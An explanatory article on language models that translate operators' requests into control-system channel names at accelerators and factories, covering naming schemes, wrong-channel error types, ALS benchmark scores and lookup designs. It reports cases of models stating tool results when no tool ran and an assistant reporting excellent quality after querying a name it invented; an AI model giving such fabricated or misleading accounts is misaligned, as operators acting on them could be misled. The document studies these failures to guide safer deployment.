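# Language-model interfaces to industrial control systems: wrong channel names and the safety case for read-only access

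## What is a control-system channel, and why ask a language model to find one?

An industrial control system is the network of sensors, controllers and computers that people use to run a large facility, such as a particle accelerator, chemical plant or power grid. Each value an operator can read or change from the control room has its own signal, called a channel. For example, the pressure at a vacuum gauge is one channel, and the current an operator sets for a magnet is another. Software uses an exact name or address, called an identifier, to access each channel.

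For most of these systems' history, anyone who wanted a value had to know its identifier or find somebody who did. In the last few years, accelerator laboratories have begun to use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work out which channels an operator's typed request refers to when it is written in ordinary words. In Berkeley Lab's short video *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*, an operator types "Show me beam position correlations from sector 4 today", and the software picks the channels, fetches the stored data and runs the analysis. Most of the examples come from accelerators because the best published evidence on how well this works does too.

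### From a sensor to the screen and back

Many accelerators run on EPICS, an open-source control system. *The EPICS control system for IsoDAR* (Weigel, Busza and colleagues) calls it the "quasi-industry standard" at large facilities. EPICS users call a channel a process variable, or PV.

ALS Controls' *Analog I/O PVs*, a manual page for one model of motor controller, describes how a sensor's voltage becomes a channel. The sensor is wired to one of eight input ports on the controller, which converts the voltage to a 12-bit number (one of 4,096 steps). A server program called an input/output controller (IOC) collects the number and publishes it, in volts, as a channel whose identifier ends in `_MON`. A control-room display requests that identifier over the network and shows the value it receives. The display needs no information about the wire or the port, so if whoever built the screen typed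 the identifier of a neighbouring port, it would show a plausible value from the wrong sensor.

Commands travel the other way, from the operator to the device. *PV Naming*, a guide from the British neutron source ISIS, gives an example in which one temperature setting has three names. The operator enters the desired value in a channel ending `TEMP:SP`. A second record, `TEMP:SP:_CALC`, does some arithmetic on it, and a third, `TEMP:SP:_RAW`, writes the result to the device. The underscore marks the last two as private to the server, so outside programs should not use them.

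The setpoint is the channel that commands a value, and the readback is a separate channel that reports the measured value. The two can differ for minutes while a heater warms up, or indefinitely if the heater has failed. If someone asks how hot the sample is and the software reads the setpoint, it will return the requested temperature instead of the measured one.

### What a name contains

`SR04C___SHD2___AM00` is a channel at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), a synchrotron at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California where electrons circling in a ring produce X-rays for experiments. The name comes without a key, so this reading is likely but unofficial. `SR` is the storage ring and `04` is its fourth sector. `C` probably marks the curved part of the sector. `SHD2` looks like the second magnet in a family of sextupoles, which make fine corrections to the beam's focusing. `AM` would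 be "analog monitor", a measured value, and `00` a running number. The underscores are padding. On the same reading, the matching setpoint's name would differ by one letter, ending in `AC00` for "analog control".

Other control systems build their identifiers differently. DOOCS is the system used at DESY, the German accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. OPC UA and Modbus are communication standards common in factories and buildings.

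| System | Form of the identifier | What a reader can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| EPICS, ISIS convention | `DOMAIN:SUBDOMAIN:TECHNICALAREA:DEVICE:SUBDEVICE:SIGNAL` | The purpose of the channel, if the site follows its own convention |
| DOOCS | `XFEL.DIAG/CAMERA/`(location)`/IMAGE` | Facility, type of device, place and property, in that order |
| OPC UA | `ns=2;s=Boiler1.Drum.Level` (invented example) | A namespace number, then whatever text or number the supplier chose |
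| Modbus | `40108` (invented example) | A register number and nothing else |

The ISIS pattern comes from ISIS's *PV Naming Conventions*, under which names should describe a function and leave out the hardware behind it. A Modbus register, by contrast, holds 16 bits and is identified only by a number, so only a separate list can connect register 40108 with a pump. The number can also be ambiguous, because many manuals count the first register of this kind as 40001, while the message on the wire counts it as 0. synApps, a collection of add-ons for EPICS, includes support for Modbus devices, so a descriptive EPICS name may be one that an engineer assigned to a Modbus register.

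### Hundreds, thousands, millions

The compact free-electron laser at UC Santa Barbara has about 300 channels (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, *From Natural Language to Control Signals*, 2025). The ALS has more than 230,000 (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, 2026). The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a larger synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, runs on a single control system of "a few million channels" (Du, Yin and colleagues, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, 2026). At one name a second, reading the full list would take five minutes for Santa Barbara, about 64 hours for the ALS and weeks for the APS.

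Size would matter less if the names followed one pattern, but mostly they don't. Old software allowed only short names. PSI's *SLS functional device naming convention*, from the Swiss Light Source, limits EPICS device names to 18 characters. It also rejects the underscore, which ALS names use, because it "was found to be ugly". Each group of engineers (magnets, vacuum, radio-frequency power) developed its own vocabulary. Established names are also hard to change. The *APS Control System Naming Convention*, from the Advanced Photon Source, requires anyone who wants to change one to notify a mailing list and get the agreement of the name's users, since the old name appears throughout their analysis and calibration software. Old names therefore remain in use alongside new conventions. Many of the APS's beamlines, the experimental stations around the ring, already existed when it settled on a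 naming rule for them, and its *EPICS Process Variable Naming Conventions* exempts several older prefixes.

The Advanced Photon Source's *Data Group*, a list from APS beamline 26, pairs each control name with its readback name. The two are identical for most entries, but for the storage-ring current they are `S:SRcurrentAI` and `S26id_SR_current`, and no rule derives one from the other. For the same beamline, Argonne National Laboratory's *Scanning probe detector channel descriptions* lists `26idcXMAP:mca5.R1` as the X-ray signal from bismuth, `R2` as the signal from titanium and `R5` as the signal from iron. A wrong final digit there gives a plausible number for a different chemical element.

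At Santa Barbara, where nobody ever imposed a naming scheme, the setpoint for the terminal voltage is named `TMVST`. An experienced operator can guess that name, but no single person can guess all the names across a large facility. Hellert, Agladze and colleagues describe the knowledge as spread over configuration files, wikis, personal notes and specialists' memories. During a fault, the operator phones the specialist. Operators who search for a channel themselves face other risks. *Finding CDS channels*, a help page from the gravitational-wave project LIGO, warns that the most accurate lists are in live configuration files, where an accidental edit could break everything, and recommends read-only ways of looking.

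Physicists were trying to avoid these names long before language models. In the early 2000s, the ALS and the Stanford synchrotron SSRL developed a "middle layer" of software that groups a curated set of channels by system, device type and function, partly to shield users from "cumbersome control system channel names". At the ALS, it now covers about 10,000 important channels, roughly 4 percent of the total.

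### How a language model comes to read a magnet

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It has no connection to a vacuum gauge, and there is little reason to expect it to have memorized the ALS's channel names, because much of the expertise at such facilities never made it into training data, as Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc point out in *Osprey* (2025). A model can still write a string that looks like an ALS identifier, because it is trained to continue patterns.

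Tool calls connect a language model to other software. Developers give the model a written description of some functions, and the model can respond with a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives its inputs. An ordinary program reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. *Part 3*, a tutorial by the ALS accelerator physics group (ALS-APG), sets up an assistant with functions for finding a channel, reading it, writing to it and retrieving its archived values. An agent is a language model that uses tool calls to work through a task in several steps, with each result influencing the next call.

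Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues describe a request at the ALS about insertion devices, which are rows of magnets above and below the beam that make it emit X-rays. Operators can widen or narrow the gap between the rows. A user asked for the smallest and largest gap of every device over the last three days, and then for a script that would move each device between those limits while measuring the beam size. A small model first turned "last three days" into dates. A component called the PV Finder then searched the middle layer for channels matching "ID gap" and "beam size", using a few permitted search functions. The agent used the resulting identifiers to pull three days of values from the archive, and a short program found the minimum and maximum for each device.

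Nothing in the ring had moved up to that point. The agent then wrote a script to move the gap through 30 settings in each direction, wait five seconds after each, and measure the beam five times. The ALS requires an operator's approval for anything that writes to the control system. The measurement took about an hour, as it would have without the agent, but preparing it took a few minutes instead of several hours.

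Every later step depended on the PV Finder returning the right channel. If it had returned the channel for a different beam-size monitor, the archive would still have supplied numbers, the script would still have run, and the plot might well have looked plausible.

### What machine protection covers

Accelerators have safeguards against operator mistakes. A machine protection system, with hardware and software independent of the operator's interface, monitors conditions such as temperature, cooling water and stray beam, and shuts off the beam or the power when one of them crosses a limit. Separate interlocks keep people away from radiation. When Sulc, Hellert and colleagues proposed AI agents for accelerators in *Towards Agentic AI on Particle Accelerators* (2024), they specified that the existing protection for equipment and people would stay independent of the AI. This protection works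 the same way whether a bad command comes from a physicist or a language model.

The protection system guards against damage, but an error can do harm without damaging anything. At the ALS, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues write, any interruption of the beam means at least 30 minutes of lost time, sometimes several hours, and stops dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines. Users lose their beam even when the protection system trips correctly. A small change to the wrong magnet may stay inside every limit and still spoil the data. The same paper doesn't treat the hardware as entirely safe either, since it lists damage among the possible results of one incorrect magnet setting. A wrong reading crosses no physical limit, so nothing trips when an assistant reports the temperature of the wrong sensor.

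### From answering questions to running experiments

The first of these assistants was not connected to a machine. Sulc, Kammering and colleagues built it at DESY by further training a small open model on accelerator papers and books (*PACuna*, 2023). Asked how many superconducting cavities the European XFEL has, it answered 800. The true figure is 808, and they graded the answer "approximately correct", but an identifier has to match exactly. In *GAIA* (2024), Mayet connected a model to a working research accelerator at DESY. In one example, a user asked for two magnets to go through a cycle, and GAIA wrote the code and asked permission before running it. The user had typed the magnets' names, `ARDLMQZM1` and `ARDLMQZM2`, so GAIA did not have to find them. Mayet also noticed that slight changes in wording sometimes changed the outcome substantially. The ALS's Accelerator Assistant, which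 followed in 2025, also took over the search for names. Its underlying software, Osprey, was in place at seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities by May 2026, according to *Status of Osprey* by Hellert, Martino and colleagues. Berkeley Lab has since put the number at eight. It is harder to tell how much routine work Osprey does at each facility. Fermilab, one of the participating laboratories, has described the AI systems of the team behind the rollout as "still in the early stages of development".

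Letting a language model search for channels creates two problems. The first is that it may return the wrong identifier, either a string that matches no channel or the name of a real channel that the operator did not mean. The second is what an agent may do with an identifier once it has one. Laboratories have so far been cautious about the second problem. A Department of Energy workshop recommended read-only access by default, with human approval for writes, and Du and colleagues report that the large majority of the Osprey deployment at the APS is read-only. Read-only access prevents the agent from sending a command to the wrong magnet, but an operator who trusts the agent's wrong reading could still send one.

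## How do language models get channel names wrong, and how often?

A language model can invent a name that matches no channel, which usually produces an error. It can also give the name of a real channel that the operator did not mean, which produces a number that often looks fine. In a May 2026 test on channel names from the ALS, the best model gave exactly the right names for 43 of 101 requests when it had examples to learn from but no database to search. The published scores don't show how many of the other 58 answers would have produced a number that looked fine.

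### Seven ways an answer can be wrong

Suppose an operator asks for the measured current in the second SHD magnet in sector 4 of the ALS storage ring, and the right channel is `SR04C___SHD2___AM00`. The examples in this table are hypothetical, and some are based on other requests.

| Error | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | `SR04_SHD2_CURRENT` | Usually an error, because no such channel exists |
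| Real channel, wrong device | `SR05C___SHD2___AM00` | The current in a magnet in sector 5 |
| Setpoint taken for readback | `SR04C___SHD2___AC00` | The current somebody requested, even if the power supply has failed |
| Incomplete or overfull set | Five of a sector's six ion pumps, or all six plus one from the next sector | A list or an average that looks normal |
| Retired or renamed channel | A name that was correct until last year's upgrade | An error if the name is gone, or an old or unrelated value if a server still provides it |
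| Wrong unit or time | A pressure in millibars labelled as torr, or yesterday's value presented as the current one | A number that is a third too high, or out of date |
| Value reported though the read failed | The read times out and the assistant answers "81.4 amperes" | An ordinary answer |

In an EPICS facility, only an invented name or a fully retired one fails visibly. Setpoints and readbacks are easy to confuse because their names are so similar. Hellert and colleagues report that in a modern EPICS system built by Cosylab for a new accelerator, the endings for setpoint, readback and command double or triple the number of channels for each adjustable quantity. A request to set the vacuum threshold needs the ending `SP`, and a request to check the pressure needs `RB`.

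Incomplete sets are hard to notice. If the model leaves out the one leaking pump of six, the operator sees five normal pressures. The model can also count one device more than once if the device has several names. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a temperature sensor on a factory soldering line that is `TT-4201` to process engineers, `%IW64` in the controller's program and `ReflowZone4` in the production software. An agent that treats these as three sensors could take three identical readings as independent confirmation.

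Channel names also change, and somebody then has to update the examples in the language model's prompt. Factory identifiers can change even when nobody renames them. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes software that connects a model of a factory process to live data over OPC UA. The software includes a step to repair identifiers that have changed after a server restart.

### A value without a reading

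Models sometimes state a result when no tool has run, as in the last row of the table. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counted how often this happened in runs where 13 models had given wrong answers. The share of these runs was zero for GPT-4o, 38.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

Much of this came from the software around the models. The proprietary models had 469 wrong runs with no tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written its tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The program accepted the final answer and ended the run without running the tool, so any tool result in the answer was the model's guess. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A laboratory therefore has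 to measure such a rate for its own combination of model and software rather than take it from somebody else's test.

A failed reading can also look like a real one before any language model is involved. According to documentation from Vaisala, a Finnish maker of industrial sensors, some of its Modbus devices send no error when a measurement is temporarily missing. For whole-number data, they return the hexadecimal value 8000, which most software will read as −32,768. If the software then divides by 100 to get degrees, it shows −327.68 °C, which an operator would notice because it is below absolute zero. But if the software averages that value with 99 readings of 20 °C, the result is 16.5 °C, which is wrong but believable.

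### Silence from EPICS, a number from Modbus

Whether a wrong name fails visibly depends largely on how the control system handles a request for something that isn't there.

EPICS software finds a channel by broadcasting its name over the network, and the server that holds the channel replies. EPICS's *Channel Access Protocol Specification* (version 1.6, 2019) forbids the other servers to answer a broadcast with "not found", so they stay silent. Newer versions also let software search over a direct connection to a server. That server may reply "not found", but the software may ignore the reply, and a later search may still succeed.

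An invented name gets no answer, and neither does a correct name whose server is switched off. The requesting program waits, tries again at longer intervals and eventually gives up. Programs differ in what they then show the operator. A 2009 logbook page from Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, clearly marks the missing values. The words "Invalid channel name" appear next to four channels of one magnet power supply, and the lines below show ordinary readings.

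Most possible EPICS names are unused. A name can have up to 60 characters, according to documentation from Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron. EPICS permits roughly 70 different characters, which gives about 10<sup>35</sup> possible strings of 19 characters. The ALS has some 230,000 channels, so a random string of that length will essentially never match one.

Language models produce names that follow the pattern of the examples they have seen, rather than random strings, and many real channels have names close to that pattern. Changing `04` to `05` in the SHD2 name probably gives the same kind of magnet one sector along, and changing `AM` to `AC` probably gives the setpoint. EPICS is good at exposing a made-up word such as `CURRENT`, but it doesn't expose a wrong digit that produces the name of another real channel.

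Modbus identifies a value by number alone. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) defines four tables of data, each with room for 65,536 items, and lets the manufacturer decide what each number refers to. A device rejects requests for addresses it doesn't have. In the specification's example, a controller with 100 registers accepts addresses 0 to 99, so a request for four registers starting at 96 succeeds, but a request for five fails with the error "illegal data address" because there is no register at address 100.

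Every address from 0 to 99 on that controller, however, returns a value. The protocol is "unaware of the significance of any particular value of any particular register", so it can't detect that a client asked for the wrong one. An invented identifier in that range is therefore also a misattributed one, because a model that makes up register 57 receives whatever value that register holds.

Off-by-one errors are especially easy to make, since item number *X* in the documentation is sent as *X* − 1. SEL, which makes equipment for power grids, attributes the confusion to manufacturers numbering their registers differently. If two programs in sequence each subtract 1, the operator gets the neighbouring register. In its documentation, Vaisala warns human engineers that reading the wrong register "may result in correct-looking values".

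### Why models fill in names they don't know

A language model generates text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text before it. The next piece after `SR04C___SHD` is almost certain to be a digit. The correct digit depends on the facility's records, but the model will write one with or without them. The name looks the same whether the model copied it from an example or assembled it from parts.

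The model has seen few local names in training, so it guesses names that would make sense elsewhere. Chethan, who works at Siemens, saw this while developing an assistant for a simulated aircraft-parts factory. A user asked about quality problems at the bonding station, and the model searched the database for `BOND-1`. That is arguably a better name than the station's real identifier, `S4`, which was chosen because the station was the fourth on the line.

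The database returned no rows for `BOND-1` rather than an error, and the assistant concluded that the station had no recorded failures and excellent quality. The station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week. Invented names are easy to catch only if the software between the model and the data returns an error, because an empty table can be mistaken for a record with no failures.

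A model may even ignore the correct name when it is available. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, first asked six models to call a tool without showing them a list of tools. Each model answered every question ten times. The most common tool name made up 61 to 78 percent of the answers, depending on the model, so the models strongly favored particular names even without a list to choose from.

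The researchers then supplied lists that always contained one correct tool. With the original names, four recent strong models picked a wrong or nonexistent tool in 3.9 to 8.6 percent of cases. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one that had a different name, the error rate rose to between 19.6 and 31.4 percent. In a related test, errors rose most on the questions where a model's habit was strongest.

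This applies only partly to channels. In a tool call such as "read this channel", the channel's identifier is a value that the model fills in, and Qi and colleagues found that habit correlated less strongly with error for values (0.30 to 0.38) than for the choice of tool (0.58 to 0.72). Models have few habits about ALS names because they have rarely seen any, but they do have habits about what a temperature or a bonding station is usually called.

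Training a model on one facility's channel names could increase its errors when those names change. Qi and colleagues tried five published methods for reducing tool errors, three of which retrain the model. All five reduced errors with the tool names they were tuned on but increased errors when the correct tool had a different name. None lowered the average error across the six versions of the tool list.

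### The test at the Advanced Light Source

In *Evaluating In-Context Learning for Advanced Light Source EPICS Process Variable Prediction*, Wu, De Chant and colleagues measured how well models can name channels without searching a database. They collected 101 requests in operators' own words, and ALS experts supplied the correct channels. Some requests are as short as "beam current". Others need several channels, such as "list the sector 11 ion pump pressures", which needs six. The correct answers contain 226 names in total, about 0.1 percent of the ALS's channels.

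Each of the 101 requests was the test question once. The model received that request, plus the other 100 with their answers as examples, and had to reply with only channel names. The researchers switched off tools and written reasoning.

They also varied how much help the model got. In the easiest version, it received a list of name fragments in alphabetical order. For "What's the RBV for the 2nd SHD in sector 4?" (RBV means readback value), the fragments were `AM00`, `SHD2` and `SR04C`, and the correct answer was `SR04C___SHD2___AM00`. A middle version hid the digits, and the hardest gave no fragments at all. The published table covers the easiest and hardest versions. These are seven of the 13 models with scores:

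| Model | Exact match with fragments | Exact match without fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 42.6% |
| o1 | 77.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.4% | 32.7% |

An exact match means the model returned every correct name and no others, so returning names for only five of the six ion pumps counts as a failure. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Flash by only one request in the right-hand column.

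Without fragments, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored the same as the much newer GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower. All 13 models fell between 29.7 and 42.6 percent. With fragments, scores varied more widely, from 55.4 to 87.1 percent, and newer models mostly did better. This pattern fits the idea that the models lacked information more than ability. A model cannot work out from general skill alone which abbreviation a group of engineers chose decades ago, so models released since May 2026 may not do much better without a list to consult.

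A second task tested whether models understood the naming pattern. Wu and colleagues split the 226 names into 139 distinct fragments and asked models which fragments appear next to each other in real names. The names contained 178 such links. The researchers also gave the models a description of ALS naming rules and the number of links to find at each level of the name.

The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.308 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that the model found). The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 proposed about 212 links, of which about 60 were correct. GLM-4.7 found 82 percent of the correct links, but only by proposing roughly 4,100 of the 9,591 possible pairs.

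These scores probably understate how many of the models' links were correct. The answer key contains only links that occur in the 226 names, so a link that exists only elsewhere among the ALS's 230,000 channels counts as a mistake. Wu and colleagues haven't yet checked whether models that do well on this task also do well at finding channels.

### How the wrong magnet scores 0.95

Wu and colleagues also report how similar the model's names are to the correct ones, character by character. The best average scores were 0.977 with fragments and 0.821 without. These scores are much higher than the exact-match rates, but they are of little use for judging safety.

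The score comes from RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing text. RapidFuzz's `ratio` function counts the characters one would have to delete or insert to turn one name into the other, divides by the combined length of the two names and subtracts the result from 1. Take the correct name `SR04C___SHD2___AM00` and the wrong answer `SR05C___SHD2___AM00`. Each has 19 characters. Replacing the 4 with a 5 takes one deletion and one insertion, so the score is:

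1 − 2/38 = 0.947

The better-known Levenshtein measure counts a replacement as one step and divides by 19, which gives the same result. The wrong name scores about 95 percent but refers to the current in a different magnet. Swapping the readback for the setpoint also changes one character and scores 0.947. If the model instead drops an underscore, the score rises to 0.973, but that name probably doesn't exist, so using it would produce a harmless error.

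Wu and colleagues' similarity score can also miss errors when the correct answer is a set of channels. For each correct name, they take the similarity of the closest name in the model's answer, then average the results. Suppose six ion pumps have 19-character names that differ by one digit. A model that returns only one of them still scores 0.96, because that name nearly matches the other five. A model that returns all six and 20 unrelated channels scores a perfect 1, because extra names don't count. Exact match marks both answers wrong, so it is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer.

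### How much weight the ALS scores can bear

The 87.1 percent figure comes from a test that gave the model fragments of the correct answer to each request, so it does not estimate how an assistant would perform in a control room. An operator who could supply those fragments would have little need for the assistant. In the SHD2 example, the model had to put three fragments in order, with only six possible orders.

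The 42.6 percent figure is closer to real use, but it could be too high or too low. The examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so for a question about sector 4, the examples may have included a nearly identical request about sector 5. That would make the test easier than real work. But a working assistant can normally search the facility's records, and systems that do so reach 90 to 97 percent on their own test questions.

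There is also no human score to compare with, so it isn't known whether 43 correct answers out of 101 is better or worse than an operator would do typing names from memory. Wu and colleagues plan to test experts and non-experts on a sample of the requests. The ALS may also be an unusually hard case, because its names accumulated over 40 years without a common scheme. A facility with descriptive names might get better results from the same models.

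The paper describes tests of 27 models, but its table lists 17, and only 13 have scores for the first task. Wu and colleagues attribute the missing scores to problems such as time-outs and replies that their software couldn't parse. The gaps don't change the best results, but they make the comparison between models less complete.

The most important gap for safety is that the scores combine invented and misattributed names. Checking every wrong answer against the ALS's channel list would separate them. If each request counted equally, Gemini 3 Flash's inexact answers without fragments would have an average similarity score of about 0.69, well below the 0.95 for a name with one wrong digit. Many of its wrong names were probably several characters off, and such names are less likely to exist. This evidence is weak, however, because empty replies would also lower the average.

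### Invented names in factories and in code

Other studies do count invented identifiers separately, although none uses accelerator channels. Chethan asked one model, Qwen3-32B, 72 ordinary questions about six simulated plants, including a drug factory and a warehouse. The model had to fill in equipment identifiers with no list to choose from. It invented identifiers for 31 of the questions, or 43 percent, and the rate ranged from 33 to 50 percent across the plants.

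According to Chethan's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, which the model treated as a sign that there was no data or no problem, and the other four caused database errors. But the results table lists the 27 empty results as a separate group from the 31 inventions, so it is unclear how many failures produced no error. In both the text and the table, only 14 of the 72 questions got an identifier that matched the database, and three of those identifiers belonged to the wrong plant.

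Error rates are lower where an agent can check what exists before it acts. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of an agent that fixes software. Of its 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (7.9 percent) relied on something that wasn't there, most often a file or a piece of code. At least one such call occurred in 43.9 percent of the runs. Many of the mistakes were small, such as asking for `env` when the code contained only `Env`.

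Most of these errors produced a clear message, but the agent didn't always recover. In 30.3 percent of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the failed step correctly, and it typically continued for another 18 steps before failing the task. The study found errors through their messages, so it would have missed an agent that opened the wrong file when that file existed. The 7.9 percent therefore excludes silent errors, whose rate is unknown.

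Agents seem less likely to notice an error when it is silent. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), agents that had chosen the wrong tool often noticed and switched to another. When the tool was right but a value in the request was wrong, as it would be with a misattributed channel, they tended to trust the reply and continue. Wrong values reduced task success by more than 12 percent in most cases, compared with less than 8 percent for wrong tools.

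*System 1 agents* (2026), however, reports no invented values in 10,888 tool calls by six agents, after correcting for false alarms. The task was easier than channel finding in one respect, because complete requests stated the values the agent needed, whereas an operator who asks for the second SHD in sector 4 hasn't stated an identifier. When a request left out a required value, the agents never made one up, but in 22 cases they used a value written somewhere else.

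## Does looking names up in a database stop models from inventing them?

Yes, as long as the software rejects every name that isn't in the facility's records, so that invented names never reach the operator. But the model can still pick a real channel that the operator didn't mean, and the records may be incomplete or out of date. In the published tests, assistants that looked names up got 90 to 97 percent of requests right. If their checks worked as described, the remaining errors were wrong or missing channels, not invented ones.

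Those figures come from a December 2025 paper by Hellert and colleagues, *From Natural Language to Control Signals*. It describes four designs for channel finding, which means turning a plain-language request into the identifiers it refers to. The table below also includes a sample result from *Part 2* of the ALS accelerator physics group's Osprey tutorial.

| Design and place | Channels | Test requests | Right answers | Delay and cost |
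|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary in the prompt, UC Santa Barbara | About 300 | 30 | Over 90% | 2–3 seconds, negligible cost |
| Tree of menus, Cosylab | 1,230 | No figure | No figure | 4–6 model calls |
| Tree of menus, Osprey tutorial | 1,050 | 47 | 47 of 47 | 5.6 seconds |
| Search agent, DESY | No figure | 60 | 58 of 60 | About 8 rounds of tool calls |
| Search agent on the raw database, ALS | Over 230,000 in the control system | No figure | "Often reasonable" | 10–20 seconds, about $1 |
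| Search agent on the middle layer, ALS | About 10,000 | 104 | 93% | Seconds, a small fraction of $1 |
| Shared ontology, Jefferson Lab and ALS | A short section of each machine | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The range of 90 to 97 percent therefore covers three tests, at Santa Barbara, at DESY and on the ALS's middle layer.

### The whole dictionary in the prompt

Santa Barbara's free-electron laser has few enough channels that the software can send the model the full list with every request. Each entry has a readable name and a description. For example, the setpoint for the terminal voltage has the address `TMVST` in the control system but appears in the list as `TerminalVoltageSetPoint`. The model chooses a readable name and an ordinary program looks up the address, so the model never receives `TMVST` and can't misspell it.

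The model first splits a request such as "pressure and temperature" into two parts. It then reads the list and picks the entries that match each part. The researchers tuned this stage to leave out a doubtful channel rather than include a wrong one. Finally, a program checks every name the model picked against the database. If a name isn't there, the program reports the failure to the model, which has at most two attempts to correct the name. Only names that pass the check appear in the answer.

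Hellert and colleagues tried this on 30 requests from experts, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. It returned exactly the right channels for more than 90 percent of the requests. In the sample run in *Part 2*, also with 30 requests about Santa Barbara's channels, 27 answers (exactly 90 percent) were perfect, two were partly right and one had no correct match.

When the final check rejects an invented name, the channel the operator wanted can be left out of the results. Suppose an operator asks for the pressures at six ion pumps and the model garbles one of the names. If both attempts to correct it fail, the operator gets only five pressures, all of them real. The model might also replace the rejected name with a real one that belongs to another pump, since the check only requires that the name exist. The published results don't show how often either happens.

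This design needs a good description of every channel. At Santa Barbara, a language model also helped write the readable names. It turned `Acc_I` into `AcceleratingTubeGradingResistorDiagnosticCurrent`, which is useful because someone who saw only `Acc_I` might take it for the current of the accelerated beam. But if the model misreads a description at this stage, the mistake will affect every later request that relies on the entry, and the check won't catch it because the name is in the database. Santa Barbara's list has only 58 entries, some of which cover a whole family of similar devices, so a specialist could review them all by hand.

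A list for a large machine would be too long. If each entry takes 30 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), 300 channels take 9,000 tokens and the ALS's 230,000 channels take about 7 million. The model would have to read the whole list again for every request. Hellert and colleagues recommend the design for up to about 1,000 channels. *Part 2* recommends a single list only for fewer than 200 channels. Above that, it recommends batches of 50 that the model searches separately, although the model may then miss connections between channels in different batches. A large facility could also give the model only a few hundred of its most important channels.

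### Down a tree, one menu at a time

If a facility's channels fit into a strict hierarchy, the model can find one by making a series of small choices. At each level, the software offers it only the options that exist there. *Part 2* follows the request "What's the beam current?" down an example tree with five levels:

| Level | Options | Choice | What a wrong choice could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
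| System | Magnets, vacuum, radio-frequency power, diagnostics | Diagnostics | The current in a magnet |
| Family | `DCCT`, `BPM`, `EMIT`, `TUNE` | `DCCT` | The beam's position |
| Device | `MAIN` | `MAIN` | There is no other option |
| Field | `CURRENT`, `STATUS` | `CURRENT` | A status signal |
| Subfield | `SP`, `RB` | `RB` | A setpoint in place of a measurement |

A `DCCT` measures the beam current without disturbing the beam. A program joins the five choices into `DIAG:DCCT[MAIN]:CURRENT:RB` and checks that this name is in the database.

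The software restricts the model's choices through a technique called constrained output, which usually works by blocking every next piece of text that can't lead to a valid option. The model then chooses among the rest.

In a made-up example, the correct top-level system is diagnostics. The model gives a probability of 60 percent to `BEAM`, which isn't a system in this tree, 25 percent to diagnostics, 10 percent to magnets and 5 percent to the other two systems together. When the software blocks `BEAM`, the other probabilities are multiplied by 2.5 so that they add up to 100 percent. Diagnostics rises to 62.5 percent and magnets to 25 percent. The model can no longer invent a system, but the chance that it picks the wrong real one rises from 15 percent to 37.5 percent.

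A mistake near the top is hard to undo because the procedure only moves down. If the model picks magnets, the next menu contains only families of magnets, and `DCCT` is not on it. The model could then end up at `MAG:QF[QF03]:CURRENT:RB`, the measured current in a focusing magnet. That channel exists, its name contains "current", and each choice after the first was sensible.

If the model is unsure, it can choose several options at one level, and the software then follows each branch separately. This makes it less likely to miss the right channel but more likely to return extra ones. In the tutorial's tree, a request for "all focusing quadrupoles" (a type of magnet) returns 48 channels, three for each of 16 magnets. The three are probably the setpoint, the readback and a stored reference value. All 48 belong to the right magnets, but the assistant still has to work out which 16 the operator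 wants.

Cosylab used this design for a new accelerator whose engineers had planned its channel names from the start. Hellert and colleagues describe a test server with 1,230 channels, 72 percent of them for the vacuum system, in a tree of six levels. Requests for channels higher in the tree can end early. For instance, the firmware version of a magnet's power supply belongs to the whole device. A request takes four to six calls to the model. The number of calls depends on the number of levels, so it is the same for a tree of 1,000 channels as for one of more than 10,000. The paper doesn't report the system's accuracy or its delay in seconds.

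The only accuracy figure for a tree is the tutorial's 47 out of 47. Its tree is a teaching example with tidy names and a description at nearly every level, so an older facility should expect lower accuracy. The tutorial also warns against relying on requests made up by developers, who tend to phrase them the way they organized the database. It describes systems that were more than 95 percent accurate in development but less than 60 percent accurate with real users, though it presents this as a common pattern, not as the result of a particular test. It advises collecting requests from at least three to five operators, physicists or engineers.

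### Six choices at 99 percent each

A tree replaces one hard choice with several easy ones, but all of them have to be right. If the model is right 99 percent of the time at each of six levels, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of reaching the right channel is:

0.99<sup>6</sup> = 0.941

About one request in 17 would then end at the wrong channel. At 95 percent per level, the chance of reaching the right channel would fall to 74 percent. For that chance to be 99 percent, the model would have to be right 99.83 percent of the time at each level.

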